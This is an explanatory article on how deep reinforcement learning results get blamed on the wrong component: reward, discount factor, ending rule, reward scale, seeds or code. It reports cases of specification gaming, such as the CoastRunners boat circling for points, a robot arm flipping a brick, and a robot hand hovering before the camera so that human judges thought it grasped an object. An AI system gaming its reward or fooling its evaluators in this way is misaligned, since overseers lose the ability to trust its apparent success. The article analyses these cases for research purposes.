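# When the wrong part was blamed: documented cases in deep reinforcement learning, from reward design to algorithm

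## What a training result depends on, and how blame can be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with, such as a video game or a simulated robot, is called its environment. The agent acts, receives a reward in the form of a number, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later, without being shown the correct action. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. People have used it to train programs to play Atari games, robots to walk and language models to solve mathematics problems.

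A disappointing result from such training is hard to explain because the agent may have been trained to maximize the wrong reward, the learning algorithm may have failed, or the program may contain a bug. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that designs training set-ups automatically, points out that a low task score does not show which part is responsible, and that changing one part can alter how useful the others are. Good results are also hard to explain, since a new algorithm can be credited with an improvement that came from another change.

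### The learning loop

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. In one of the book's examples, a robot collects empty cans. The state is the battery's charge level, and the actions are to search, wait or recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. An episode is one run of the loop from start to finish, such as one play of a game. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

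The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, rather than just the next reward. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ (gamma), so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, explains that the discount factor keeps the sum finite when a task has no end and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. An agent with γ at 0.9 therefore plans for about ten steps.

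A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onwards. A deep agent has to learn an estimate of it, and waiting for every episode to finish is a slow way to get the data, so many algorithms bootstrap. They train the estimate for one state on the next reward plus the estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ. If the reward is −1, the next state's estimate is 5 and γ is 0.9, the training target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If the task ends at that step, there is no next state to count, so the target is just −1. Bista (2026), in a guide also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that code which omits this exception teaches the agent to expect rewards from beyond the end of the episode. The bug usually doesn't cause a crash, but it makes the agent learn badly.

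Some algorithms learn values and derive the policy from them. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains. For an action a in state s, the update is proportional to A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the agent's average in the same state. Suppose two actions, tried equally often, return 10 and 12. Raw returns would push both probabilities up, but the advantages are −1 and +1, so the update makes the first action less likely and the second more likely. Using advantages makes the updates less noisy without biasing them, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

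Language models fit the same scheme. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probability distribution over tokens.

### Five places where a fault can sit

Designers start with an intended goal before they write any code, and that goal may be vague. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) list passenger experience among the things that should matter in autonomous driving, but concede that they have no precise definition of it.

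The coded reward is the designer's attempt to express the goal in numbers. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a self-driving car for the share of the route it covers. A car that always stops exactly halfway would then receive the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though they would much rather use the second. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the designer wants achieved, without hints about how to achieve it, because a chess agent rewarded for captures may take pieces and lose the game. Specification gaming is the usual name for behaviour that scores well on the coded reward but fails the designer's goal.

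A training result also depends on the rule for ending episodes. An episode ends by termination when the task itself is over, for example because the robot fell or the game finished, and by time-out when it reaches the step limit first. The rule determines which rewards the agent can still collect, so changing it can change the best behaviour even if the reward function stays the same.

The code that runs can differ from the equations and pseudocode published as the algorithm. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, measured how much difference this can make. They gave the same settings to five implementations of DQN, the algorithm behind the early Atari agents, and the learning curves still differed starkly. The libraries differed in details such as whether they filled missing video frames with copies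 or zeros, and whether they began reducing random exploration immediately or after a delay. Hundal and colleagues then repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of one of its algorithms, and two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. Differences of this kind also contributed to a long argument over PPO and TRPO, two policy-gradient algorithms.

Faults occur in all these areas in ordinary practice. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, reviewed 2,787 items from developer forums and code repositories and sorted the genuine faults into 48 types, including badly chosen or badly scaled rewards, wrong flags for termination and time-out, and poor settings for network updates. They focused on people who use existing libraries, so their list omits most errors made while writing an algorithm from scratch.

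Sources differ on where the discount factor belongs. Thomas and colleagues treat it as part of the reward function. Knox and colleagues treat driving tasks as undiscounted and regard discounting as an aid to learning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the reward and the discount factor as a pair, because both are needed to determine which of two behaviours ranks higher. It is safer to consider them together when looking for faults.

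### How firm a new verdict is

A misattribution occurs when people credit a good or bad result to one component and an intervention later shows that another component produced it. The evidence for the new explanation can be strong or weak.

The strongest test of blame is an ablation, which changes one component, keeps everything else fixed, and trains again with several random seeds. Jin and colleagues ran one on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and leave. They kept the observations, the reward and the exploration method, and replaced only the learner and its settings. Task completion after 300,000 steps rose from 20% to 100%. Someone who had seen only the 20% result could easily have blamed the reward and rewritten it. Because the learner and its settings changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

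Training length also matters, because stopping an ablation early can reverse its conclusion. On the same task, one of their candidate designs had a success rate of 79.9% after 75,000 steps but only 5.2% by 300,000. Another started at 8.0% and reached 99.5% at 150,000.

Swapping one part for a known good one is an old debugging method. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes it for a system that first finds a cat in a photograph and then names its breed. The tester replaces the detector's output with a hand-drawn box, and if the system then names the breed correctly, the detector was at fault. This works because the parts run in a fixed order. In reinforcement learning the parts form a loop, because the policy determines the data the agent trains on next. Replacing a part therefore usually requires a whole new training run, which partly explains why people so often skip the test.

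Changing several things at once gives weaker evidence about what caused a result. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of post-mortems on language-model training, advises changing one variable per run but describes a case where two changed. In a run on programming tasks, the variety of the model's output (its entropy) fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. For the next run, Verma changed a rule that limits each update and added a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The collapse did not recur. At least one of the changes helped, but it is impossible to tell from these two runs which one did, or whether both were necessary.

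The weakest evidence is an argument without an experiment, in which someone names a mechanism that could have produced the result but doesn't test it. The evidence for Verma's broadest conclusion is almost as weak. Verma concludes that almost nothing people blame on the algorithm is the algorithm's fault, and that the usual causes are the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. This judgement comes from watching many runs fail on one or a few graphics processors. It is a sensible guide to where to look first, but it is not a count of causes, and no single experiment could test it.

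### The return comparison

One useful check avoids the time and compute that retraining takes. It adds up the coded reward for the behaviour the designer wanted and for the behaviour the agent learned, then compares the two returns to see which is higher.

Ng calls the general form of this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. The learned landings are rougher than a human pilot's. If the pilot's landing scores higher under the coded reward, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward needs to be improved. The test works with any behaviour that is clearly better than the agent's, even if it is imperfect.

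In a toy example, an agent starts 15 steps from a goal and one step from a pit. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and falling into the pit ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to walk to the goal, but the trained agent jumps into the pit because the total penalty is 1 instead of 15.

With a reward of 10 at the goal, walking to the goal returns 10 − 15 = −5 and jumping into the pit returns −1. An agent that jumps has found the better option, so the reward is at fault. With a reward of 30, walking returns 30 − 15 = +15, so an agent that still jumps has failed to learn.

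With a discount factor of 0.9, the fifteen step costs total about 7.94. The goal reward arrives with the fifteenth step, so it is multiplied by 0.9¹⁴, which reduces it to about 6.86. The walk is then worth about −1.08, which is again less than the pit is worth.

| Goal reward | Discount factor | Return of the walk | Return of the pit | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −5 | −1 | pit |
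| 30 | 1 | +15 | −1 | walk |
| 30 | 0.9 | −1.08 | −1 | pit |
| 30 | 0.91 | −0.40 | −1 | walk |

Without discounting, any goal reward above 14 is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has to exceed about 30.3. The comparison should therefore use the discount factor the agent trained with, but it is worth taking a minute to repeat the calculation without discounting. If the two calculations favour different behaviours, as they do here, discounting is the reason the unwanted behaviour earns more return. On Murphy's reading, the agent plans about ten steps ahead, so it gives little weight to a goal 15 steps away.

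The ending rule matters just as much. If the goal reward stays at 10 with no discounting, but the pit sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, and episodes time out after 100 steps, then jumping into the pit only wastes a step. An agent that never reaches the goal scores −100, while walking to the goal scores −5, the best available result. Strictly speaking, a failed comparison therefore points to the combination of reward, discount factor and ending rule.

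Knox and colleagues applied the same idea to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. The comparison required no training, but it shows only that the rewards rank the two outcomes wrongly, not that any particular agent crashed for that reason. When behaviour already looks suspicious, they suggest editing the recorded run as little as possible to remove the bad part and checking whether the return drops.

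Eight of those ten papers clearly added rewards meant as hints to the learner. Only three of the eight reported returns. The other five judged their agents on other measures, so a reader cannot tell how many of the agents' collisions came from a poor reward and how many from poor learning.

A reward can pass the comparison and still be at fault, because the comparison covers only the behaviours somebody thought to include. *CriticHack* (2026) documents such a case. A robot was trained on a drawer task with Robometer, a learned model that scored the robot's attempts. As training went on, the robot succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often. When the same training used the simulator's own completion signal, only successes increased. Robometer scored successes above failures, but it also scored wrong-object attempts above most other failures, so training made them more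 common too.

A reward can also rank everything correctly and still be nearly impossible to learn from. In the toy case with a goal reward of 30, an agent that falls into the pit in every early episode never receives the 30. The comparison suggests that the learner is at fault, but a designer might reasonably change the reward instead. This problem is common in practice. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from two automatic design systems, Eureka and URDP, and found that 21.2% of Eureka's and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal. Agents exploited 10.4% and 4.7% respectively, less than half as many in both cases.

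The comparison also doesn't show whether the fault is in the published algorithm or in its code. If the walk scores higher and the agent still jumps, the algorithm's equations may be unsuited to the task, or a programmer may have mistyped one of them. Neither explanation changes the two returns, so distinguishing between them takes another experiment, such as training a second implementation of the same algorithm with the same settings.

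Finally, somebody has to supply the intended behaviour. In a grid world, a programmer can script it in a few lines. Bista recommends running scripted policies before any training anyway, because impossible scores expose a broken simulator. Ng's helicopter had a human pilot who could demonstrate the intended behaviour. If nobody can yet do the task, there may be no such behaviour to score.

A rougher check is to compare the success indicated by the reward with success measured independently. *SOLE-R1* (2026) does this for robots whose only reward comes from a model that watches video of their attempts. It classes a failure as reward hacking if reported success is high but true success is low, and as signal-limited if both are low. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were reward hacking. SOLE-R1's own model usually recognised a failed attempt,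 but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. A broken learning algorithm would also produce low success on both measures, so that pattern alone does not show whether the reward is to blame.

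## Reward clipping and reward scale in Atari and robot control, 2013–2018

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. If two behaviours have returns of 30 and 20, multiplying by 100 gives 3,000 and 2,000, and the first is still better. Comparing returns therefore can't show whether the rewards have a suitable scale. But a neural network may learn well at one scale and fail at another, and the failure looks just like one caused by a weak algorithm.

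To control the scale of rewards, researchers in this period clipped them in Atari games, limiting each one to a fixed range, and multiplied them by a constant in simulated robot tasks. Clipping can change which behaviour is best, but people sometimes treated the two methods as the same.

### Why a network is sensitive to the size of rewards

A deep agent learns values by reducing the error between its estimate and a training target. If the estimate is 0 and the target is 1, the error is 1. If the rewards are multiplied by 100, the error becomes 100. With the usual squared-error loss, the gradient grows in proportion, so the network's weights move 100 times as far unless the learning rate is reduced.

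*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that larger rewards disrupt a network's earlier layers more than its last layer. Suppose the last layer multiplies a signal h from the earlier layers by a weight w. The update to w is proportional to the error. The update to the earlier layers is proportional to the error times w, because the error passes back through w. Doubling the rewards doubles the errors and, once the last layer has adapted, doubles w too, so the earlier layers' updates quadruple. Rewards 100 times larger make those updates 10,000 times larger, which can change the weights so much that the network performs badly. A step size small enough to prevent this makes learning very slow when rewards are small.

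Large values can also saturate a network's units, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives as a reason for rescaling rewards. A tanh unit's output, for example, stays between −1 and 1 and flattens out for large inputs. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5, so a unit with an input that large hardly learns.

In deep reinforcement learning, the targets change as the agent learns, so engineers can't measure them before training and rescale them once, as they could in ordinary supervised learning. The targets include the agent's own estimates, and returns grow as the agent improves, so a scale that works early in training may not work later.

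### DQN's clipped rewards

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first version of DQN on seven Atari games. They wanted to use the same network design, algorithm and settings for every game, but the scale of the scores varies widely between games. They therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, but still evaluated the agents on the real scores. The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. Clipping limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for every game.

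The agents beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues took this as evidence that their approach was robust enough to handle many games without game-specific information. They also warned that clipping rewards might hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later objected that clipping does bring in knowledge about the games. It assumes that collecting rewards often is nearly as good as collecting a high total. That is a good rule of thumb in Atari, but it fails elsewhere, and it sometimes fails in Atari too. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, and a clipped agent receives 1 for it, the same as for a reward of 10. Suppose an agent has to choose between a single reward of 1,600 and three rewards of 10:

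| Choice | Original return | Rewards divided by 1,600 | Rewards clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rewards of 10 | 30 | 0.019 | 3 |

Dividing keeps the order and clipping reverses it. A better learning algorithm would only make the clipped agent pass up the 1,600 more reliably.

### Pop-Art and the return of the real scores

To see whether an agent could manage without clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. They ran it on 57 games in three versions: with clipping, without clipping, and without clipping but with a normalisation method called Pop-Art. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It works as follows:

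1. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the agent converts it into a real value estimate, σn + μ.
2. When a new training target Y arrives, the algorithm changes μ, a running mean of the targets, to (1 − β)μ + βY, where β is a small constant. It updates a running mean of the squared targets in the same way and calculates σ, the targets' standard deviation, from the two means.
3. It multiplies the last layer's weights by σ_old/σ_new and changes that layer's constant term from b to (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new. This cancels the effect of step 2, so the value estimate for every state stays exactly where it was.
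4. It compares n with the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ, and takes an ordinary gradient step.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 5 and β is 0.2, and the network outputs 1 for a state, which makes the value estimate 5. A target of 10 then changes μ to 2 and σ to 6. Step 3 changes the output from 1 to 0.5, so the value estimate is still 6 × 0.5 + 2 = 5. The normalised target is about 1.33, so the network learns from an error of about 0.83 instead of the raw error of 5. With β at 0.0001, normalised targets stay between −100 and 100, however large the raw target.

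Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether step 3 was needed on a small problem. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into decimal, but once in every thousand examples it received 65,535. The full method did much better than normalising without step 3, which led to high errors after each outlier because the new scale also changed the estimates for all the other numbers.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (2016) measured the typical size of the gradients in each Atari game. Across 95% of the games, the sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. When updates differ a millionfold between games, a single step size is far too large for some games and far too small for others.

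Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Relative to human scores, the median difference was only +0.4%, but individual games changed a great deal:

| Game | Random play | Double DQN, clipped | Double DQN, Pop-Art without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
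| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 7,492 | 483 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game a level, but the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor was partly responsible, because at 0.99 it made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training agents with a different discount factor.

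In Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor, the Pop-Art agent did worse than random play, which a change of goal doesn't explain. The Pop-Art agent was supposed to maximise points, yet in Star Gunner the clipped agent earned about 100 times as many. Unless discounting reverses such a large gap, this indicates a problem with learning. Removing the clipping corrected the reward but also made learning harder in some games.

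These scores don't show how badly the agent would have done with neither clipping nor Pop-Art. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, supplied that comparison in a harder setting, where a single network had to play all 57 games. They used IMPALA, a system that trains one agent on many copies of an environment in parallel, and extended Pop-Art to keep a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance, the median scores were:

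| Agent | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that IMPALA could not learn many games at once. Hessel and colleagues also checked whether Pop-Art helped only because it made the network larger, since their version gives each game its own value output. They trained another agent with the extra outputs but no normalisation, and it did slightly worse than plain IMPALA. The improvement therefore came from normalisation, a conclusion about as firm as any from this period.

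Pop-Art also helped when the rewards were already clipped. Clipping makes individual rewards similar in size, but a game that gives a reward every second still produces much larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute.

### Reward scale in simulated robots

A similar episode occurred in simulated robot control with DDPG, an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to estimate the return of an action, and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimated returns. A badly scaled reward disrupts the critic's training first, and then the actor's, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

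*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared DDPG with other algorithms on 31 tasks. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), Duan and colleagues multiplied all of DDPG's rewards by 0.1 to make the algorithm more stable, and later work adopted the same number. Islam and colleagues tested this rescaling on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. It brought no improvement, and on HalfCheetah returns were much higher without it. A paper that used DDPG at 0.1 as its baseline could therefore have made its new algorithm look better than it was.

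Henderson and colleagues tried a wider range of reward scales on the same two tasks, with five runs per setting. DDPG performed much worse at very small scales on both tasks, and on HalfCheetah it failed to learn at scales below 0.01. Scales of 1 and 10 often worked well. Otherwise, the effects were inconsistent across tasks and scales.

Henderson and colleagues ran the experiment with and without layer normalisation, which adjusts the signals inside each layer of a network to a standard mean and spread. Adding it changed how the reward scale affected the results. Because layer normalisation changes the network but not the task, they concluded that the sensitivity to reward scale probably came from training deep networks by gradient descent. Their experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism further. One possible contributor is the penalty on large weights in their critic's loss, which has more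 influence when small rewards make the errors small.

Multiplying rewards by 0.1 and clipping them both shrink the values that the network has to learn, but clipping may also change which behaviour is best. Henderson and colleagues' description of the multiplication as akin to clipping in Atari is therefore misleading. An agent with rescaled rewards can still learn the best behaviour for the original task once the network and its settings suit the smaller numbers.

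### Random seeds and codebases

Another experiment by Henderson and colleagues shows that five runs per setting can be too few for a reliable comparison. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Islam and colleagues had reported the same test earlier, along with one on Hopper that found no significant difference (p = 0.18).

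Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and most of these would show a smaller difference between the groups. The experiment shows that five runs can be misleading, but not how often they are. Published comparisons often used even less evidence. Some of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed averaged only three runs, and others reported only the best few.

The same doubt applies to the reward-scale experiments. DDPG's average return on HalfCheetah was 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,664 to 6,574. With that much noise, a modest difference between reward scales of 1 and 10 may not be detectable, although a complete failure to learn would be.

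Henderson and colleagues also compared different programs that implement the same algorithm. With the same network sizes and other main settings, they obtained these average returns after two million steps (± one standard error, five runs each):

| Algorithm | Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
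| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, DDPG scored about 20 times higher than TRPO when both came from OpenAI Baselines, but TRPO scored slightly higher when its original code was compared with rllab's DDPG. The programs differed in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. For example, rllab's TRPO estimated values with a linear function, while the others used a neural network.

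Network size and the choice of task could matter just as much. PPO's return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when the two layers of its policy network were enlarged from 64 units each to 400 and 300. DDPG had the highest average return of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. An agent could earn a return of about 130 on Swimmer by curling up and flailing, so a rising learning curve didn't necessarily mean that it had learned to swim.

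### The search for a correct scale

By the end of 2017, researchers had settled on several different reward scales for DDPG. Duan and colleagues had used 0.1, Islam and colleagues got better results with 1, and Henderson and colleagues often did well with 1 or 10. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) tried six scales from 0.0005 to 1 and chose 0.01 for both Hopper and HalfCheetah, at the edge of the range where Henderson and colleagues saw DDPG fail. That search also varied the learning rate, the network sizes, the discount factor and other settings, which probably explains much of the disagreement. How well a reward scale works depends on the step size and the network, so one scale was unlikely to suit every implementation, and a poor result at a single scale is weak evidence against DDPG.

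Later methods mostly replaced hand-picked reward scales with automatic ones. Pop-Art and its successors calculate a scale from the data and keep adjusting it as the agent improves, and common PPO code also rescales rewards during training. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains why dividing rewards by their standard deviation can fail. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the discount factor or on any constant part of the reward. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has rewards with a standard deviation of 0, but its return in an endless task is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with 0.99. The scale should depend on the return because that is what the network has to learn.

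Reward scale still causes problems in some kinds of systems, despite automatic scaling. MBPO, an algorithm that trains partly on experience generated by a learned model, later had problems with unscaled reward targets. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a Double DQN agent that adjusts a setting of a search algorithm while it looks for a string of n ones, a standard test problem. Dividing the rewards by n worked very well for n = 50 and 100 but helped only slightly for n = 200 and 300. With the scaled reward, performance peaked early in training and later became unstable.

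## Odd behaviour that the reward had asked for, 2016–2026

A badly scaled reward can keep an agent from learning. Other agents learn well but look broken because their reward favours behaviour nobody wanted. Someone who watches such an agent without looking at its score will probably blame the learning algorithm. The return comparison can correct that mistake by checking whether the intended behaviour would have scored higher than the learned one. In some famous cases, though, its result is less clear than the usual retelling suggests.

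### The CoastRunners boat

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from those points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

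OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning algorithms handled racing games, assuming that the score would reflect racing. The algorithm had worked correctly, but the score measured something other than racing. Someone watching a video of the boat would therefore have wrongly concluded that the algorithm had failed, while someone who saw only the benchmark score would have thought it raced better than people do.

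The 20% figure isn't the best basis for comparing returns, because the human players may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points. OpenAI also makes the stronger claim that the loop scores more than anyone can by completing the course normally. If so, a better learning algorithm would still have circled the lagoon, only more efficiently.

The published record has too little detail to check this. OpenAI doesn't give raw scores, the number of runs or the name of the algorithm, and doesn't explain how it worked out the best score for a normal race. The rule for ending an episode could also matter, because if finishing the course ended it, a racing boat would stop collecting points while a circling boat carried on. The reward was very probably at fault, but the evidence is one short account from OpenAI, which didn't report retraining the agent with a different reward.

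### The Lego-stacking arm

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used an extended version of DDPG to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when only finished stacks were rewarded, because random movements almost never produce a stack. They therefore added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack.

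While they were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They explain only that the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) add, in the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down.

Popov and colleagues published no returns for flipping, so applying the return comparison requires guessing which rewards were in force. If only the height of the brick's bottom face counted, and the two bricks are the same size, flipping would earn as much as stacking, because both put that face one brick's height above the table. Flipping would also earn it sooner, so the reward would be at fault.

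The answer changes if the arm could also earn the reward of 1 for stacking. Episodes lasted 150 steps, and Popov and colleagues treat a return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking, which implies that the arm received the 1 at every step after the bricks were in place. Suppose that it could flip the brick in 10 steps or stack it in 50, and ignore the small rewards it might collect before then:

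| Discount factor | Return of flipping (0.25 per step) | Return of stacking (1 per step) | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 100 | stacking |
| 0.99 | 17.1 | 38.4 | stacking |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.5 | flipping |

With a discount factor of 0.99 or more, an arm that kept flipping the brick would have missed a better option. The wrong reference point would still explain why flipping was attractive, but the learner's exploration would be partly to blame.

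Another failure from the same project raises the same problem. The arm sometimes held the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues count this as a mistake in the reward. With the published values, though, the arm would lose a total reward of 1 by letting go for four steps, and would regain it within two steps of finishing the stack. Stacking had the higher return unless the episode was almost over.

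The algorithm was capable of the task. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials with random starting positions. By then Popov and colleagues had changed the rewards and experimented with starting some episodes partway through the task, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the reference point.

### A success and a failure at once

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. They write that an agent exploiting a loophole is good news for a researcher developing learning algorithms, because it has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The same behaviour is a failure for an engineer who wants an agent to stack bricks, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute that failure to the specification rather than to any flaw in the algorithm.

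A better algorithm can therefore produce a worse result. A weak learner may never find the loophole and settle for something close to what the designer wanted, while a strong one finds an intricate solution that is quite different. Someone comparing the two by watching them would think the stronger algorithm was worse.

Surprising behaviour isn't always bad. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with the flipped brick at one end and, at the other, move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. They concede they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

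Their account of the boat implies a different remedy from OpenAI's. They describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal. Shaping can leave the best behaviour unchanged if designers derive it from a potential, a number attached to each state. The agent then receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to its starting state gains no net shaping reward. But in OpenAI's account, the targets were the only source of reward, and the boat received none for finishing. Correcting the shaping would not have been enough, because somebody would first have had to write a reward for racing.

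Krakovna and colleagues also include cases where the fault was outside the reward formula. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. In another, people judged videos of a robot hand trying to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

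### Survival bonuses in simulated walking

When a walking robot stands still, comparing returns points to a cause other than a bad reward, although the behaviour resembles the earlier cases. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots with linear policies, in which each action is a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. To improve a policy, they nudged all its weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and ran an episode with each version. They repeated this for many directions and shifted the weights towards the versions that received higher returns.

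In several standard walking tasks, the reward includes a survival bonus for every time step on which the robot hasn't fallen. The bonus is 5 for Humanoid, a simulated human body, so a Humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Mania and colleagues found that these bonuses led their method to policies that stood still for the whole episode.

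Standing still wasn't the best available behaviour, however. Their best walking policies earned more than 11,500 under the same reward, an average of 11.5 per step, of which 5 was the bonus. The difficulty is in getting from one to the other, because a robot that has only begun to learn to walk usually falls over. Even if it moved as well as the best policies until it fell, it would have to stay up for about 435 steps to match the return from standing still:

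| Behaviour | Return with the bonus | Return without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | about 5,000 | about 0 |
| Walks well for 50 steps, then falls | 575 | 325 |
| Walks well for 1,000 steps | 11,500 | 6,500 |

Long walks rank first in both columns, but the bonus changes the order of the other two behaviours. With the bonus, nearly all small random changes to a standing policy lower the return, which is why Mania and colleagues called the standing policies "likely local optima". Without it, taking a few steps and then falling earns a higher return than standing.

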